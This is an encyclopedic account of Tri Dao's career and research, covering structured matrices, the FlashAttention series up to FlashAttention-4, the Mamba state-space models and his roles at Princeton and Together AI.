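# Tri Dao's career at Stanford, Princeton and Together AI

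## Studies at Stanford and the Hazy Research lab, 2012 to 2023

Tri Dao is a computer scientist who works on making large neural networks faster to train and run. He is an assistant professor at Princeton University and, according to his home page, co-founder and chief scientist of Together AI, the company behind RedPajama, an open dataset for training language models. He became known for FlashAttention and Mamba. FlashAttention, from 2022, is a faster way to compute the central operation of language models. Nearly all large language models share this operation, so computing it faster lowers the cost of training and running them. Dao's 2024 *Curriculum Vitae* lists Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI among the organizations that use FlashAttention. Mamba, which Dao and Albert Gu published in 2023, is an alternative to that operation.

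Both lines of research go back to Dao's doctorate at Stanford, where he studied from 2012 to 2023.

### Transformers, attention and graphics processors

Most large language models are Transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A Transformer passes a sequence of elements, such as the words or word fragments of a text, through many layers. The main operation in each layer is attention, which compares every element with every other and uses the results to set how much information each element takes from the others.

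In symbols, the layer turns a sequence of N elements into three tables of numbers, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, each with N rows and d columns. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives an N-by-N table of similarity scores. A function named softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of the rows of V:

softmax(QKᵀ)V

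The N-by-N table of scores makes attention computationally demanding. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where N was 1,024 and d was 64. Q, K and V hold about 65,000 numbers each, and the table holds more than a million. A text twice as long needs four times as many scores, so researchers say that attention scales quadratically with text length.

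This problem affects both training and inference. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, using a very large set of examples. Each step runs the model forward, measures the error and then works backward through the layers to find how each weight should change, so the computer must store the intermediate results or recompute them. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce output, has no backward pass. But a Transformer that generates text keeps data about all the earlier elements in memory, and that data grows with the text.

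Most of this work happens on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU kernel is a program that runs one operation. It loads data from the GPU's main memory, computes, and writes the result back. Programmers can fuse several operations into one kernel, which loads the data once and avoids the memory reads and writes between operations.

### Degrees and jobs

Dao came to Stanford in September 2012 planning to major in economics, but took a few mathematics classes in the first week. "I immediately decided that I was going to be a math major," he recalled in *FlashAttention 2*, a July 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast. In June 2016 he finished a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, which he had begun in September 2014. He did his doctorate in computer science from September 2016 to June 2023, and also earned a master's in statistics between January 2018 and January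 2019. He was a teaching assistant for four courses, on matrix methods, convex optimization, machine learning and probabilistic graphical models.

Dao also held four jobs in industry during these years. In the summer of 2014 he interned as a software engineer at Google in Mountain View, where he designed machine learning algorithms to find the best advertisements for each advertiser's ad group. In the summer of 2016, between his bachelor's degree and doctorate, he worked as a quantitative researcher at the trading firm Citadel Securities in Chicago, where he developed a way to generate features, the input variables of a predictive model, from large trading datasets. He also built a system that tuned trading strategies by black-box optimization, which means trying settings and judging them only by their results.

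The third job, an internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2020, was closer to academic research. Dao worked on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and developed a new loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that improved the student's performance. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) covers the same subject and probably came out of that summer's work.

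Dao worked on large Transformers only in the last of these jobs, as a part-time PhD fellow at Adept AI, a San Francisco start-up, from October 2022 to June 2023. He had given a talk there on FlashAttention a few months before. At Adept, he developed Transformers that modeled how people use tools in a web browser. He also sped up training and inference across many machines, and trained language models on sequences of 16,000 elements, about sixteen times GPT-2's limit.

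### Work with Christopher Ré and Stefano Ermon

Dao had two doctoral supervisors, the Stanford computer scientists Christopher Ré and Stefano Ermon. Dao's publication list includes 27 papers from the doctoral years. Ré co-wrote 23 of them, and Ermon co-wrote seven, including four with Ré.

Dao's first paper with Ré addressed a mathematical problem not directly related to language models. *Gaussian Quadrature for Kernel Features* (Dao, De Sa and Ré, 2017) is about kernel methods, which classify data using a function that measures how similar two data points are (these kernels are unrelated to GPU kernels). Comparing all n data points directly takes an n-by-n table, which grows quadratically, as the computation in attention does. The usual alternative was to approximate the similarity function from random samples, which took on the order of 1/ε² samples to keep the error to at most ε. Dao,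 De Sa and Ré instead chose the sample points by a fixed rule from numerical integration. They proved that, for data with a fixed number of dimensions, the number of points needed grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. However, the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they brought back some random sampling for high-dimensional data. On real image and speech data, the combination cut the approximation error by up to a factor of three.

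With Ermon, Dao worked on counting problems that are too hard to solve exactly. *Adaptive Hashing for Model Counting* (Kuck, Dao et al., 2020) presents a method for estimating how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a logical formula. Existing methods added random constraints to the formula, made them gradually stricter, and checked each time whether any solution remained. The new method used the solutions found along the way to choose better constraints. Together with a second technique for reducing random variation, this raised the guaranteed minimum count by a median factor of 2¹³ (about 8,000) across 1,198 test formulas.

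A companion paper, *Approximating the Permanent by Sampling from Adaptive Partitions* (Kuck, Dao and colleagues, 2019), concerned the permanent of a matrix, a sum with one term for every possible way of pairing its rows with its columns. Programs that track several moving objects use it to work out which measurement belongs to which object. Computer scientists had already proved that an algorithm could approximate the permanent in polynomial time, which in theory counts as efficient, but Kuck, Dao and colleagues pointed out that hardly anyone used it. Its running time grew roughly as n⁷, and even ignoring constants it did no better than exact calculation until matrices reached 40 by 40, a size that takes days on a laptop. Their own method drew random pairings with exactly the right probabilities and, on some matrices, was more than 25 times faster than earlier sampling methods. Some years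 later, Dao encountered the same gap between theoretical and practical efficiency with attention.

Both supervisors joined Dao and Albert Gu on a paper about memory in 2020. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, asked how a program can summarize everything it has seen so far in a fixed amount of space, and update the summary as new data comes in. They treated the past as a curve, approximated the curve with a polynomial, and stored only the polynomial's N coefficients. The coefficients c change over time according to a linear equation,

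dc/dt = A(t)c(t) + B(t)f(t),

where f is the incoming signal and A and B are known in advance. A program can therefore fold in each new value without going back to the old ones. In the version that gives all of the past equal weight, an update takes a number of operations proportional to N. Gu and Dao shared first authorship and settled the order of their names by a coin flip. The idea of a fixed-size state standing in for an ever longer past later became the basis of Mamba.

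### How Hazy Research worked

Ré's group at Stanford is called Hazy Research. Its website says the group is interested in the mathematical foundations of machine learning and the systems people build with it, and prefers projects that involve both. Dao told Latent Space that some members worked on algorithms and theory, some built systems, and some worked on applications such as medical imaging and seizure detection. Theorists handed an idea to the systems people, who put it into working software and reported where it failed. The applications people then tried it on their own problems. Dao valued their commitment to those problems. He said that many machine learning researchers whose method fails on seizure detection will look for another task, but someone whose job is seizure detection wants to know why it failed.

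Ré also told students to read textbooks as well as the newest papers, and happily let Dao do so. At the start of his doctorate, Dao studied how to multiply a matrix by a vector and which matrices allow a fast method. He admitted that this "seems to have nothing to do with AI", but said the period gave him mathematical maturity and a taste for research problems. Dao gave this fond account about a month after he graduated. The papers do support one part of it, since objections from people who built systems changed what he worked on.

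### From counting operations to measuring time

The early matrix work measured efficiency mainly by counting arithmetic operations. Multiplying an N-by-N matrix by a vector normally takes N² multiplications, but there are shortcuts for some matrices with a regular pattern, known as structured matrices. The most famous shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, needs about N log N operations. In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a computer could find such shortcuts by itself. They wrote the matrix as a product of log₂N simpler matrices, named butterfly factors after their shape, each with two nonzero numbers in every row. They then used training to adjust those numbers until the product reproduced the desired transform. The method recovered the fast Fourier transform to machine precision for sizes up to 1,024.

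Multiplying a vector by an ordinary 1,024 by 1,024 matrix takes 1,048,576 multiplications. Ten butterfly factors with two nonzero numbers per row take 20,480, about one fiftieth as many. But even with a specially written kernel, butterfly multiplication on a GPU only began to run faster than ordinary multiplication at around this size, so a fiftyfold reduction in operations was barely enough to save any time. Dao and his coauthors did report timings in 2019, including a fourfold speedup in inference for a small compressed network, but their theory was about the number of operations.

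Attention posed the same problem on a larger scale. Many researchers tried to avoid its quadratic growth in computation and memory by approximating the table of scores. Sparse methods computed only the entries likely to be large and treated the rest as zero. Low-rank methods replaced the whole table with the product of two much thinner ones. *Scatterbrain* (Chen, Dao et al., 2021) showed that sparse methods do well when each element attends strongly to a few others, and low-rank methods when attention is spread widely. Simply adding the two approximations counts some entries twice, so Chen and Dao, who led the work jointly, had the sparse part store only the difference between the true score and the low-rank estimate. In an image-recognition model that others had trained, this reduced attention's memory use by 98% and the model's accuracy by 1%.

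Dao worked on approximate attention for a few years, then found that people who trained large models tended not to use it. The approximations lost some quality, and although they did less arithmetic, they often ran no faster. This surprised him. "I was missing a bunch of ideas from the system side," he told Latent Space. Running time also depends on how much data a program reads and writes and how much of the work can run in parallel, which he said systems researchers had worked out long before.

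In December 2021, two months after the attention paper, Dao, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Pixelated Butterfly* that common measures such as operation counts "do not map well to modern hardware designed for block computation". A GPU takes as long to fetch one number from memory as to fetch the whole block around it, so most of each fetch is wasted when the nonzero numbers in a matrix are scattered. They cited an earlier finding that a network with 99% of its weights set to zero can run as slowly as a full one. Dao's own butterfly matrices had this flaw, and they were also slow because a GPU had to multiply by their factors one after another.

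The paper repaired both. Dao and Chen grouped the nonzero numbers into blocks of a size that the hardware handles well, typically 32 by 32. They also replaced the product of factors with a sum, which a GPU can process in parallel. The replacement rests on a standard approximation. If λ is small, then

(I + λB₁)(I + λB₂) ≈ I + λ(B₁ + B₂),

because the leftover term contains λ² and is smaller still. The sum cannot represent every matrix that matters, so they added a low-rank part to make up for it. A medium-sized GPT-2 trained this way reached the same quality as the original 2.5 times faster. Dao later summed up this line of work for Imbue, an AI company that interviewed him in 2023: "there are ways to make sparsity hardware-friendly".

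FlashAttention returned to attention in 2022 and applied the same reasoning, this time without approximation. On an Nvidia A100, a GPU common at the time, the main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and moves at most 2 terabytes a second. The small memory next to the computing units holds about 20 megabytes in total but is roughly ten times as fast. Dao and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 on that chip. The standard method performed 66.6 billion arithmetic operations, moved 40.3 gigabytes to and from main memory, and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention performed 75.2 billion operations, 13% more, but moved only 4.4 gigabytes and finished in 7.3 milliseconds.

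The number of operations still mattered, though. FlashAttention's arithmetic grows with the square of the sequence length, and in the same paper some approximate methods began to run faster than it on sequences longer than about 1,000 elements. Dao, whom Ré had told to read older literature, traced the idea of reducing memory traffic to the 1980s, when banks had to sort each day's transactions overnight and programmers designed sorting methods around slow disks and fast memory.

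### The dissertation

Dao's dissertation, *Hardware-aware algorithms for efficient machine learning* (2023), brought together three lines of research on algorithms designed around how a chip moves data as well as how fast it calculates. The first is structured sparsity, which started with his work on butterfly matrices. Dao reports some of the first sparse training methods to make large models train twice as fast in wall-clock time without losing quality. The second is FlashAttention, which was two to four times as fast as the best existing implementations of attention and used 10 to 20 times less memory. The third is state-space models, which, like HiPPO, keep a fixed-size summary of the past. Dao studied why early versions had done poorly on language, changed their design to let them express more, and wrote algorithms to train them efficiently on GPUs. The largest had several billion parameters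 and were competitive with Transformers.

Dao's work with Ermon on counting problems did not become one of the three lines of research. Ermon and Ré supervised the dissertation, and Kunle Olukotun, a Stanford specialist in processor design, was the third reader.

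## Research with Dan Fu, Albert Gu and other collaborators

Ré and Atri Rudra, a theoretical computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, co-wrote the main papers in all three lines of research in Dao's dissertation. Beidi Chen worked with Dao on structured matrices, Dan Fu on FlashAttention and state-space models, and Albert Gu on structured matrices and state-space models.

Dao's *Publications* page uses asterisks, which usually indicate equal contribution, to mark Dao and Chen on *Scatterbrain* and *Pixelated Butterfly*, Dao and Fu on the state-space model H3, and Dao and Gu on HiPPO, Mamba and Mamba-2. The 2019 butterfly paper, its 2022 successor *Monarch* and the first FlashAttention paper have no asterisks and list Dao first.

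### Structured matrices: from butterfly to Monarch

Dao, Gu, Matthew Eichhorn, Rudra and Ré wrote the 2019 paper on butterfly factorizations, and most of them also wrote *Kaleidoscope*, a 2020 paper about products of butterfly matrices. In theory, these products can express any structured matrix with nearly the fewest possible parameters and operations. But few people used structured matrices because the savings seldom reduced running time, as Dao and colleagues acknowledged in the FlashAttention paper.

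Structured matrices have to compete with ordinary matrix multiplication, which Dao told Latent Space is "probably the most optimized subroutine on the planet". Nvidia's GPUs have special circuits for it, called tensor cores, which multiply small, full blocks of numbers. A butterfly factor has only two nonzero numbers in each row, so it makes little use of these circuits. A structured matrix therefore has to either save enough arithmetic to make up for running on the slower parts of the chip or have a pattern that the tensor cores can handle.

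*Monarch*, which Dao, Chen, Nimit Sohoni and colleagues published in 2022, took the second route. A Monarch matrix is a product of two matrices with a fixed reordering of the elements in between. Each of these factors has nonzero numbers only in full square blocks along its diagonal. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, each factor can have 32 blocks of 32 by 32. The first factor mixes the elements within each group of 32. The reordering then sends each group's elements to 32 different groups, so after the second factor every output can depend on every input.

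The two factors hold 65,536 numbers, so multiplying a vector by them takes 65,536 multiplications. That is a sixteenth of the 1,048,576 needed for an ordinary matrix, but more than three times the 20,480 needed for the ten butterfly factors. The ratio of Monarch's operation count to butterfly's also grows with matrix size. Monarch's advantage is that the GPU does two rounds of small, dense matrix multiplications instead of ten rounds of scattered multiplications.

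### How FlashAttention works

Dao wrote the first FlashAttention paper with Fu, then a fellow doctoral student at Stanford, and with Ermon, Rudra and Ré. FlashAttention addresses the slow transfer of data between a GPU's main memory, which holds the inputs and outputs, and the small, fast memory beside its processors. On an A100, each of the 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of this fast memory. Multiplying large matrices takes so much arithmetic per number fetched that the slow memory barely affects the speed. Softmax does very little arithmetic per number, so the processors are mostly waiting for data.

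An example shows how much data standard attention moves. Transformers run several attention computations, or heads, side by side in every layer. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), each row of Q, K and V has 64 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. For one head, the three inputs take up

3 × 4,096 × 64 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 MB,

but the table of scores takes up

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 33.6 MB.

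The table is too big to fit in all of the chip's fast memory combined. The standard method writes it to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by V. These four transfers of 33.6 MB each move about 134 MB to process 1.6 MB of input.

FlashAttention never writes the table of attention scores to main memory. It cuts Q, K and V into blocks small enough for the fast memory, a technique called tiling. A single kernel loads one block of K and V at a time, goes through the blocks of Q, computes the scores for each pair of blocks on the chip, and adds their contribution to the output.

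Softmax makes this difficult. To turn a score into a weight, it divides the score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials across the whole row, and a program that has read only one block does not know that sum yet. The solution, the online softmax, is to keep two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of the exponentials of all scores so far, after subtracting m from each. (Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer, and cancels out in the division.) When a new block arrives with its own maximum m′ and sum ℓ′, the program updates them:

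m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) ℓ′

It rescales the output so far in the same way.

Take a row with just two scores, 1 and 3, in separate blocks, belonging to rows v₁ and v₂ of V. After the first block, the maximum is 1, the sum is e⁰ = 1, and the output is simply v₁. The second block has a maximum of 3 and a sum of 1. The program multiplies the old sum by e^(1 − 3) ≈ 0.135 and adds the new one, which gives 1.135. The output becomes

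(0.135 v₁ + 1 × v₂) / 1.135 ≈ 0.119 v₁ + 0.881 v₂.

Computing softmax on both scores at once gives weights of e¹/(e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.119 and e³/(e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.881. The two calculations agree exactly because multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by e⁻³ turns one into the other.

During training, the backward pass needs the table of weights again. Saving it would bring back the memory traffic, so FlashAttention saves only the output and the running numbers for each row, and recomputes the weights block by block on the chip. Programmers had long used recomputation to save memory, but it normally made programs slower. Here it also saves time, because redoing the arithmetic is faster than fetching the table.

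Dao and colleagues also calculated how often each method reads and writes main memory. For N tokens, each represented by a row of d numbers, and fast memory that holds M numbers, standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² reads and writes, and FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M. If d is 64, d² is 4,096, while 100 kilobytes of fast memory hold about 50,000 two-byte numbers, so FlashAttention needs far fewer, though its total still grows with the square of N. They proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better for every size of fast memory, because when M is about as large as the inputs, N²d²/M shrinks to Nd, the number of reads needed to load the inputs once.

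### Speed and memory tests

The speedup in attention carried over to the training of whole models. On eight A100s, Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018, to a set accuracy in an average of 17.4 minutes. Nvidia's code, which had set the record in an industry benchmark, took 20.0. The gains were larger for GPT-2, where they compared FlashAttention with two widely used programs on the same machine:

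| Model | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

The finished models were equally good, as they should be when the calculation is exact.

In tests of attention alone, FlashAttention's memory use grew only in proportion to text length. On a 40-gigabyte GPU, Linformer, an approximate method, was the only competitor that could also handle 64,000 tokens, and it needed twice as much memory.

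The savings made it practical to train on longer texts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM could train it with a limit of 1,024, and it predicted text better. Longer inputs also helped a model classify long documents. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

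In a harder test, Path-X, a model must decide whether a line connects two points in an image that it receives as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. Earlier Transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing. A Transformer with FlashAttention got 61.4% right, better than chance but far from solving the task. On a version with 65,536 pixels, the team reached 63.1% by skipping most blocks of the table, using the butterfly pattern from Dao's matrix work to choose which to keep. This block-sparse variant is approximate, unlike FlashAttention itself.

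### Earlier work and the MLPerf entries

Dao told Latent Space that "a lot of the ideas" in FlashAttention "have already been there in the literature." Systems programmers already knew about tiling and fusing operations, and researchers at Nvidia had published the online softmax in 2018. In late 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google used the online softmax to compute attention in pieces and also recomputed the attention scores in the backward pass. The FlashAttention code started from an attention kernel by Young-Jun Ko in Apex, an Nvidia library.

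Rabe and Staats came closest, but they aimed to reduce peak memory use, and their method ran at about the same speed as standard attention or slightly slower. Dao and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of memory reads and writes, which saves both time and memory. They also kept a single running output instead of one for each block, and worked out a simpler backward pass by hand. Their contribution was to combine known techniques for a different goal and to write code fast enough to show that the approach worked. Dao recalled telling one of his supervisors, while they were writing the paper, that the code would matter most.

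Writing FlashAttention's fused kernel took months of low-level programming. Researchers who wanted to change one step inside attention could not use it, and a kernel tuned for one generation of GPUs might not suit the next. Dao and new collaborators have since redesigned FlashAttention for newer chips, most recently as FlashAttention-4 in 2026.

The work had an outside test within weeks of the paper in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how long a system takes to train a standard model to a set accuracy. insideHPC's *MLPerf Results Highlight More Capable ML Training* (2022) lists Hazy Research among the first-time entrants in the June 2022 round, alongside companies such as ASUSTeK and MosaicML. Dao's entry trained BERT on eight A100s in 17.402 minutes, according to an article reposted on cur.at, and Nvidia's took 18.442 minutes on the same configuration.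 The lead was under 6%, smaller than in the paper, which compared against Nvidia's code from an earlier round.

For the next round, in November 2022, Hazy Research worked with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Dao co-wrote a Microsoft post, *Azure Collaborates with Hazy Research and NVIDIA to Achieve Unmatched MLPerf Results* (Affaticati, Doomra and colleagues, 2022), which reported training BERT in under two minutes on 16 virtual machines with eight A100s each. No other entrant did so with 16 machines, though that is a narrow category. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reprinted by StatNano (2022), eight of Intel's new Gaudi2 chips narrowly beat eight A100s running Hazy Research's software.

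Nvidia's entry in that round is better evidence of FlashAttention's influence. Nvidia's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* describes a new attention kernel "inspired by the FlashAttention algorithm". Like FlashAttention, the kernel recomputed the softmax in the backward pass. It improved BERT's total training time by 8%.

### State-space models: from HiPPO to H3

However fast FlashAttention is, its arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by replacing attention altogether. In 2021 Gu, Karan Goel and Ré, without Dao, built on HiPPO's fixed-size summary of the past to make S4, a neural network layer. At each step t, the layer updates its state h with the new input x and computes an output y from it:

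hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

Ā controls how the old state carries over, B̄ how the input enters, and C how the layer reads the state.

In S4, these three matrices stay the same throughout a text, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weights CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄ and so on depend only on how far back each input is, which lets a GPU apply them to a whole text at once during training. When generating text, the model updates its state step by step, and its memory use does not grow.

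S4 and its relatives did well on continuous signals such as audio but worse on language. Dao, Fu and colleagues tried to fix this with H3, short for *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They started from linear attention, an approximation of attention that can also run as a step-by-step update, and replaced its simple update rule with S4. H3 places the state-space layer between two gates, which multiply its input and output by other signals computed from the text. A short additional layer in front gives it access to the few preceding tokens.

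Fu became an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego in January 2026, according to Fu's home page. Fu is also a distinguished research scientist at Together AI and is building the company's GPU kernel team. Fu and Dao were still publishing together in 2026, on compressing model weights to speed up inference.

### Mamba

H3's gates depended on the text, but the update rule inside its state-space layer did not. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argued that this fixed rule was the main weakness of such models on language. They illustrated it with a task in which a model must copy certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. If the spacing is always the same, a fixed rule works because the model only has to know when to copy. If the spacing is random, the model must use each token's content to decide whether to keep it, which a fixed rule cannot do.

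Mamba therefore computes B, C and a step size Δ from each token. Another matrix, A, stays fixed after training, but the model computes Ā as exp(ΔA), so the rate of forgetting also varies from token to token. Suppose the state is a single number and A is −1. If a token produces a Δ of 0.01, the state keeps e^(−0.01), or 99%, of its old value and takes in little of the new token. If Δ is 3, it keeps 5% and the new token dominates. This lets the model skip filler and retain important information for a long time.

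This change ruled out the training shortcut, since the weights no longer depend on distance alone. Gu and Dao had to calculate the states themselves, which take up many times as much space as the input. Using an approach similar to FlashAttention's, they wrote a kernel that keeps the expanded states in fast memory and never writes them to main memory. The kernel also computes the updates in parallel. On an A100 it ran up to three times as fast as earlier methods.

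In 2023, Mamba generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. Its three-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice as large, and on common-sense questions it scored four points higher on average than Pythia-3B, an open Transformer of the same size. On audio and DNA, Mamba's performance kept improving as sequences grew to a million elements. These models were small even for the time, however, and Gu and Dao compared sizes and scaling trends in detail only up to about one billion parameters.

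Gu, at Carnegie Mellon University, and Dao, at Princeton, wrote the paper without other coauthors. Their names are listed alphabetically by first name, according to a footnote. Gu is still on the Carnegie Mellon faculty and also works at Cartesia, a voice AI company.

### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Gu and Dao's next version, Mamba-2, appeared in 2024 in a paper titled *Transformers are SSMs* (SSM is short for state-space model), with Dao's name first. It simplified A so that all the numbers in a state fade at the same rate. Writing out the updates then gives, up to a scaling factor,

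yₜ = Σ (Cₜ · Bₛ) aₜₛ xₛ,

where the sum runs over all tokens s up to t, and aₜₛ is the total fading between s and t. This looks a lot like attention. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, with fading in place of softmax. The same model can thus run as a step-by-step update or as multiplications of matrices, and the second form suits the tensor cores that butterfly matrices could not use.

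Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mamba-3* that the simplification made Mamba-2 faster to train but less expressive than the original Mamba, so it performed worse with the same inference budget. It also failed at simple tracking tasks, such as telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. It left much of the GPU idle when generating text, because each new token requires little arithmetic but moves the whole state through memory.

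Mamba-3, from March 2026, is the latest version and addresses these problems with three changes. Its update uses the previous input as well as the current one, which approximates the underlying continuous equation more accurately. Its state consists of complex numbers, which can rotate as well as shrink. For example, rotating by half a turn for every 1 in the input tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It also processes several inputs and outputs together in each update. This takes up to four times as much arithmetic as Mamba-2 for a state of the same size, but about the same time, because the processors would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from memory.

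In tests with 1.5 billion parameters, the full version of Mamba-3 averaged 2.2 percentage points higher than a Transformer on standard language tasks, 1.9 higher than Mamba-2, and 1.8 higher than Gated DeltaNet, the strongest competing model of its kind. It predicted text as well as Mamba-2 with a state half the size, which halves the delay in generation. On arithmetic tasks that require keeping track of a running result, it was almost perfect, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

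Mamba-3 has been compared with other models at 1.5 billion parameters, which doesn't show how it would perform at the size of leading models. At larger scales, developers have mostly combined attention with layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. Lahoti and colleagues cite hybrid models of this kind from Nvidia, Tencent and others, which match the performance of pure Transformers much more efficiently.

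The division of work had also changed by then. Mamba-3 lists Aakash Lahoti, Kevin Li, Berlin Chen and Caitlin Wang, from Gu's and Dao's universities, as joint first authors and Dao and Gu as equal advisers. The same four worked with Gu, Dao and others on *GPU Hierarchy Meets Structured Matrices*, a 2026 paper on fast algorithms for state-space models.

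## Posts at Princeton and Together AI, and honors

Dao finished his doctorate in June 2023. On July 17, Together AI (2023) introduced him as "our new Chief Scientist" and mentioned that he was also an incoming assistant professor at Princeton. He started at Princeton in 2024.

### The two appointments

Together AI is a cloud company founded in 2022. Its customers rent GPUs and fine-tune or run open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dao wrote in the announcement that he was joining to make open-source AI more accessible and better able to compete on cost. The planned research aimed to make training, fine-tuning and inference as efficient and widely available as possible. Faster kernels also help the company's business by letting it serve more customers with the same GPUs. But FlashAttention-2, which came out with the announcement, was open source, so competitors could use it too.

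Dao also wanted to work with people he trusted. Percy Liang and Ce Zhang, two of the company's founders, had written two papers with him and Ré in 2022, one on training large models on a scattered mix of machines and the other on fine-tuning them over slow networks. Academia appealed to Dao because it allows riskier bets and gives researchers time to understand things.

Princeton University's formal record of the appointment, *Board approves six faculty appointments* (2024), is dated January 31. It lists Dao as one of two new assistant professors who "joins the faculty in September 2024". Dao's CV gives June as the start.

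The first of two larger discrepancies concerns Dao's part in founding Together AI. The company was about a year old when it announced its "new" chief scientist, but Dao's 2024 CV gives the title as "Founding Chief Scientist", starting in July 2023. Among later descriptions, Princeton University's *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences* (2025) and his home page call him the company's co-founder, and Together AI's conference page *MLSys 2026* lists him as "Founder & Chief Scientist".

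The other discrepancy is between Princeton's own pages, which give different titles for Dao. Princeton University's *Tri Dao*, a profile on the computer science department's website, describes him as a visiting research scholar who was "previously an assistant professor at Princeton". The wording was the same in September 2025 and on December 5, 2026. Between those dates, however, a university news item in November 2025, another profile on the department's site in April 2026 and the engineering school's page in August 2026 all called him an assistant professor. Dao's home page, which has news from October 2026, gives the same title. Most of the evidence therefore supports assistant professor.

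### FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4

Dao's best-known work in these posts is a series of new versions of FlashAttention. Each uses more of a chip's computing power than a direct port of the previous version would.

| Version | Nvidia chip | Main change | Highest speed, as a share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | Keeps the table of scores out of main memory | 40% |
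| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | Divides the work better among processors | 74% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | Computes softmax while multiplying matrices | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | Relieves the units that compute exponentials | 71% |

The last three percentages are similar, but the chips became much faster. Their maximum speed for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers rose from 312 trillion operations a second on the A100 to about 1,000 trillion on the H100 and 2,250 trillion on the B200.

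Dao wrote the FlashAttention-2 paper alone. The first version of FlashAttention had reached at most 124 trillion operations a second on an A100, while well-written matrix multiplication came much closer to the maximum. One reason for the gap was the arithmetic in softmax, which runs outside the A100's tensor cores. The tensor cores do 312 trillion operations a second, but the other units do only 19.5 trillion, so each operation there takes 16 times as long. FlashAttention-2 reorganizes the online softmax to rescale the running output less often.

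Another reason was that many processors went unused. The first version gave each attention head of each text to one of the A100's 108 processors. A GPU training on two long texts with 16 heads each would have only 32 pieces of work, leaving at least 76 processors idle. Long texts usually come in small batches because they need so much memory, so the problem was worst for the texts FlashAttention was meant to help with. FlashAttention-2 also splits each text into sections and gives them to different processors.

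Dao also changed how each processor divides its work among warps, which are groups of 32 threads. The first version gave each warp a share of the keys and values, so every warp produced a partial result for the same rows of the output. The warps then had to write these results to shared memory, wait for each other and add them up. In FlashAttention-2, each warp takes a share of the queries instead and computes its own rows of the output, so there are no partial results to combine.

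Together these changes made attention about twice as fast, at up to 230 trillion operations a second. Training a whole GPT-style model became up to 1.3 times as fast as with the first FlashAttention, a smaller gain because attention is only part of the work. Dao said developers could train a model on texts of 16,000 tokens for what texts of 8,000 had cost before.

The same code ran on the newer H100 at up to 335 trillion operations a second, only about a third of that chip's maximum. The H100 can move data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time, but only if the program is organized for it. FlashAttention-3, which Dao wrote with Jay Shah, Ganesh Bikshandi and others, has some warps (groups of threads) that only move data and others that only compute. It also alternates between two blocks of the output, so that the tensor cores multiply matrices for one block while other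 units compute softmax for the other. Together AI's *FlashAttention-3* reports a speedup of up to two times. The software can also use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take half the space.

On the B200, the main obstacle was a different one. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, a paper Dao co-wrote, start from the fact that its tensor cores are twice as fast as the H100's, while the units that compute exponentials for softmax are no faster. Take a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers in each row. The two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³ operations, and one of the B200's processors does 8,192 per clock cycle:

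4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

The block also needs 128² exponentials, at 16 per cycle:

128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles

On an H100, the multiplications take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024, so the exponentials can easily finish while the multiplications run. On a B200, the two take equally long, so any delay in the exponentials holds up the tensor cores.

FlashAttention-4 therefore also uses the chip's ordinary arithmetic units to approximate the exponential function with a polynomial. It skips the rescaling step of the online softmax when unnecessary. In the backward pass, shared memory is the bottleneck, so the program keeps more intermediate results in a new memory attached to the tensor cores. It also lets processors work in pairs, each loading only half of one of the matrices.

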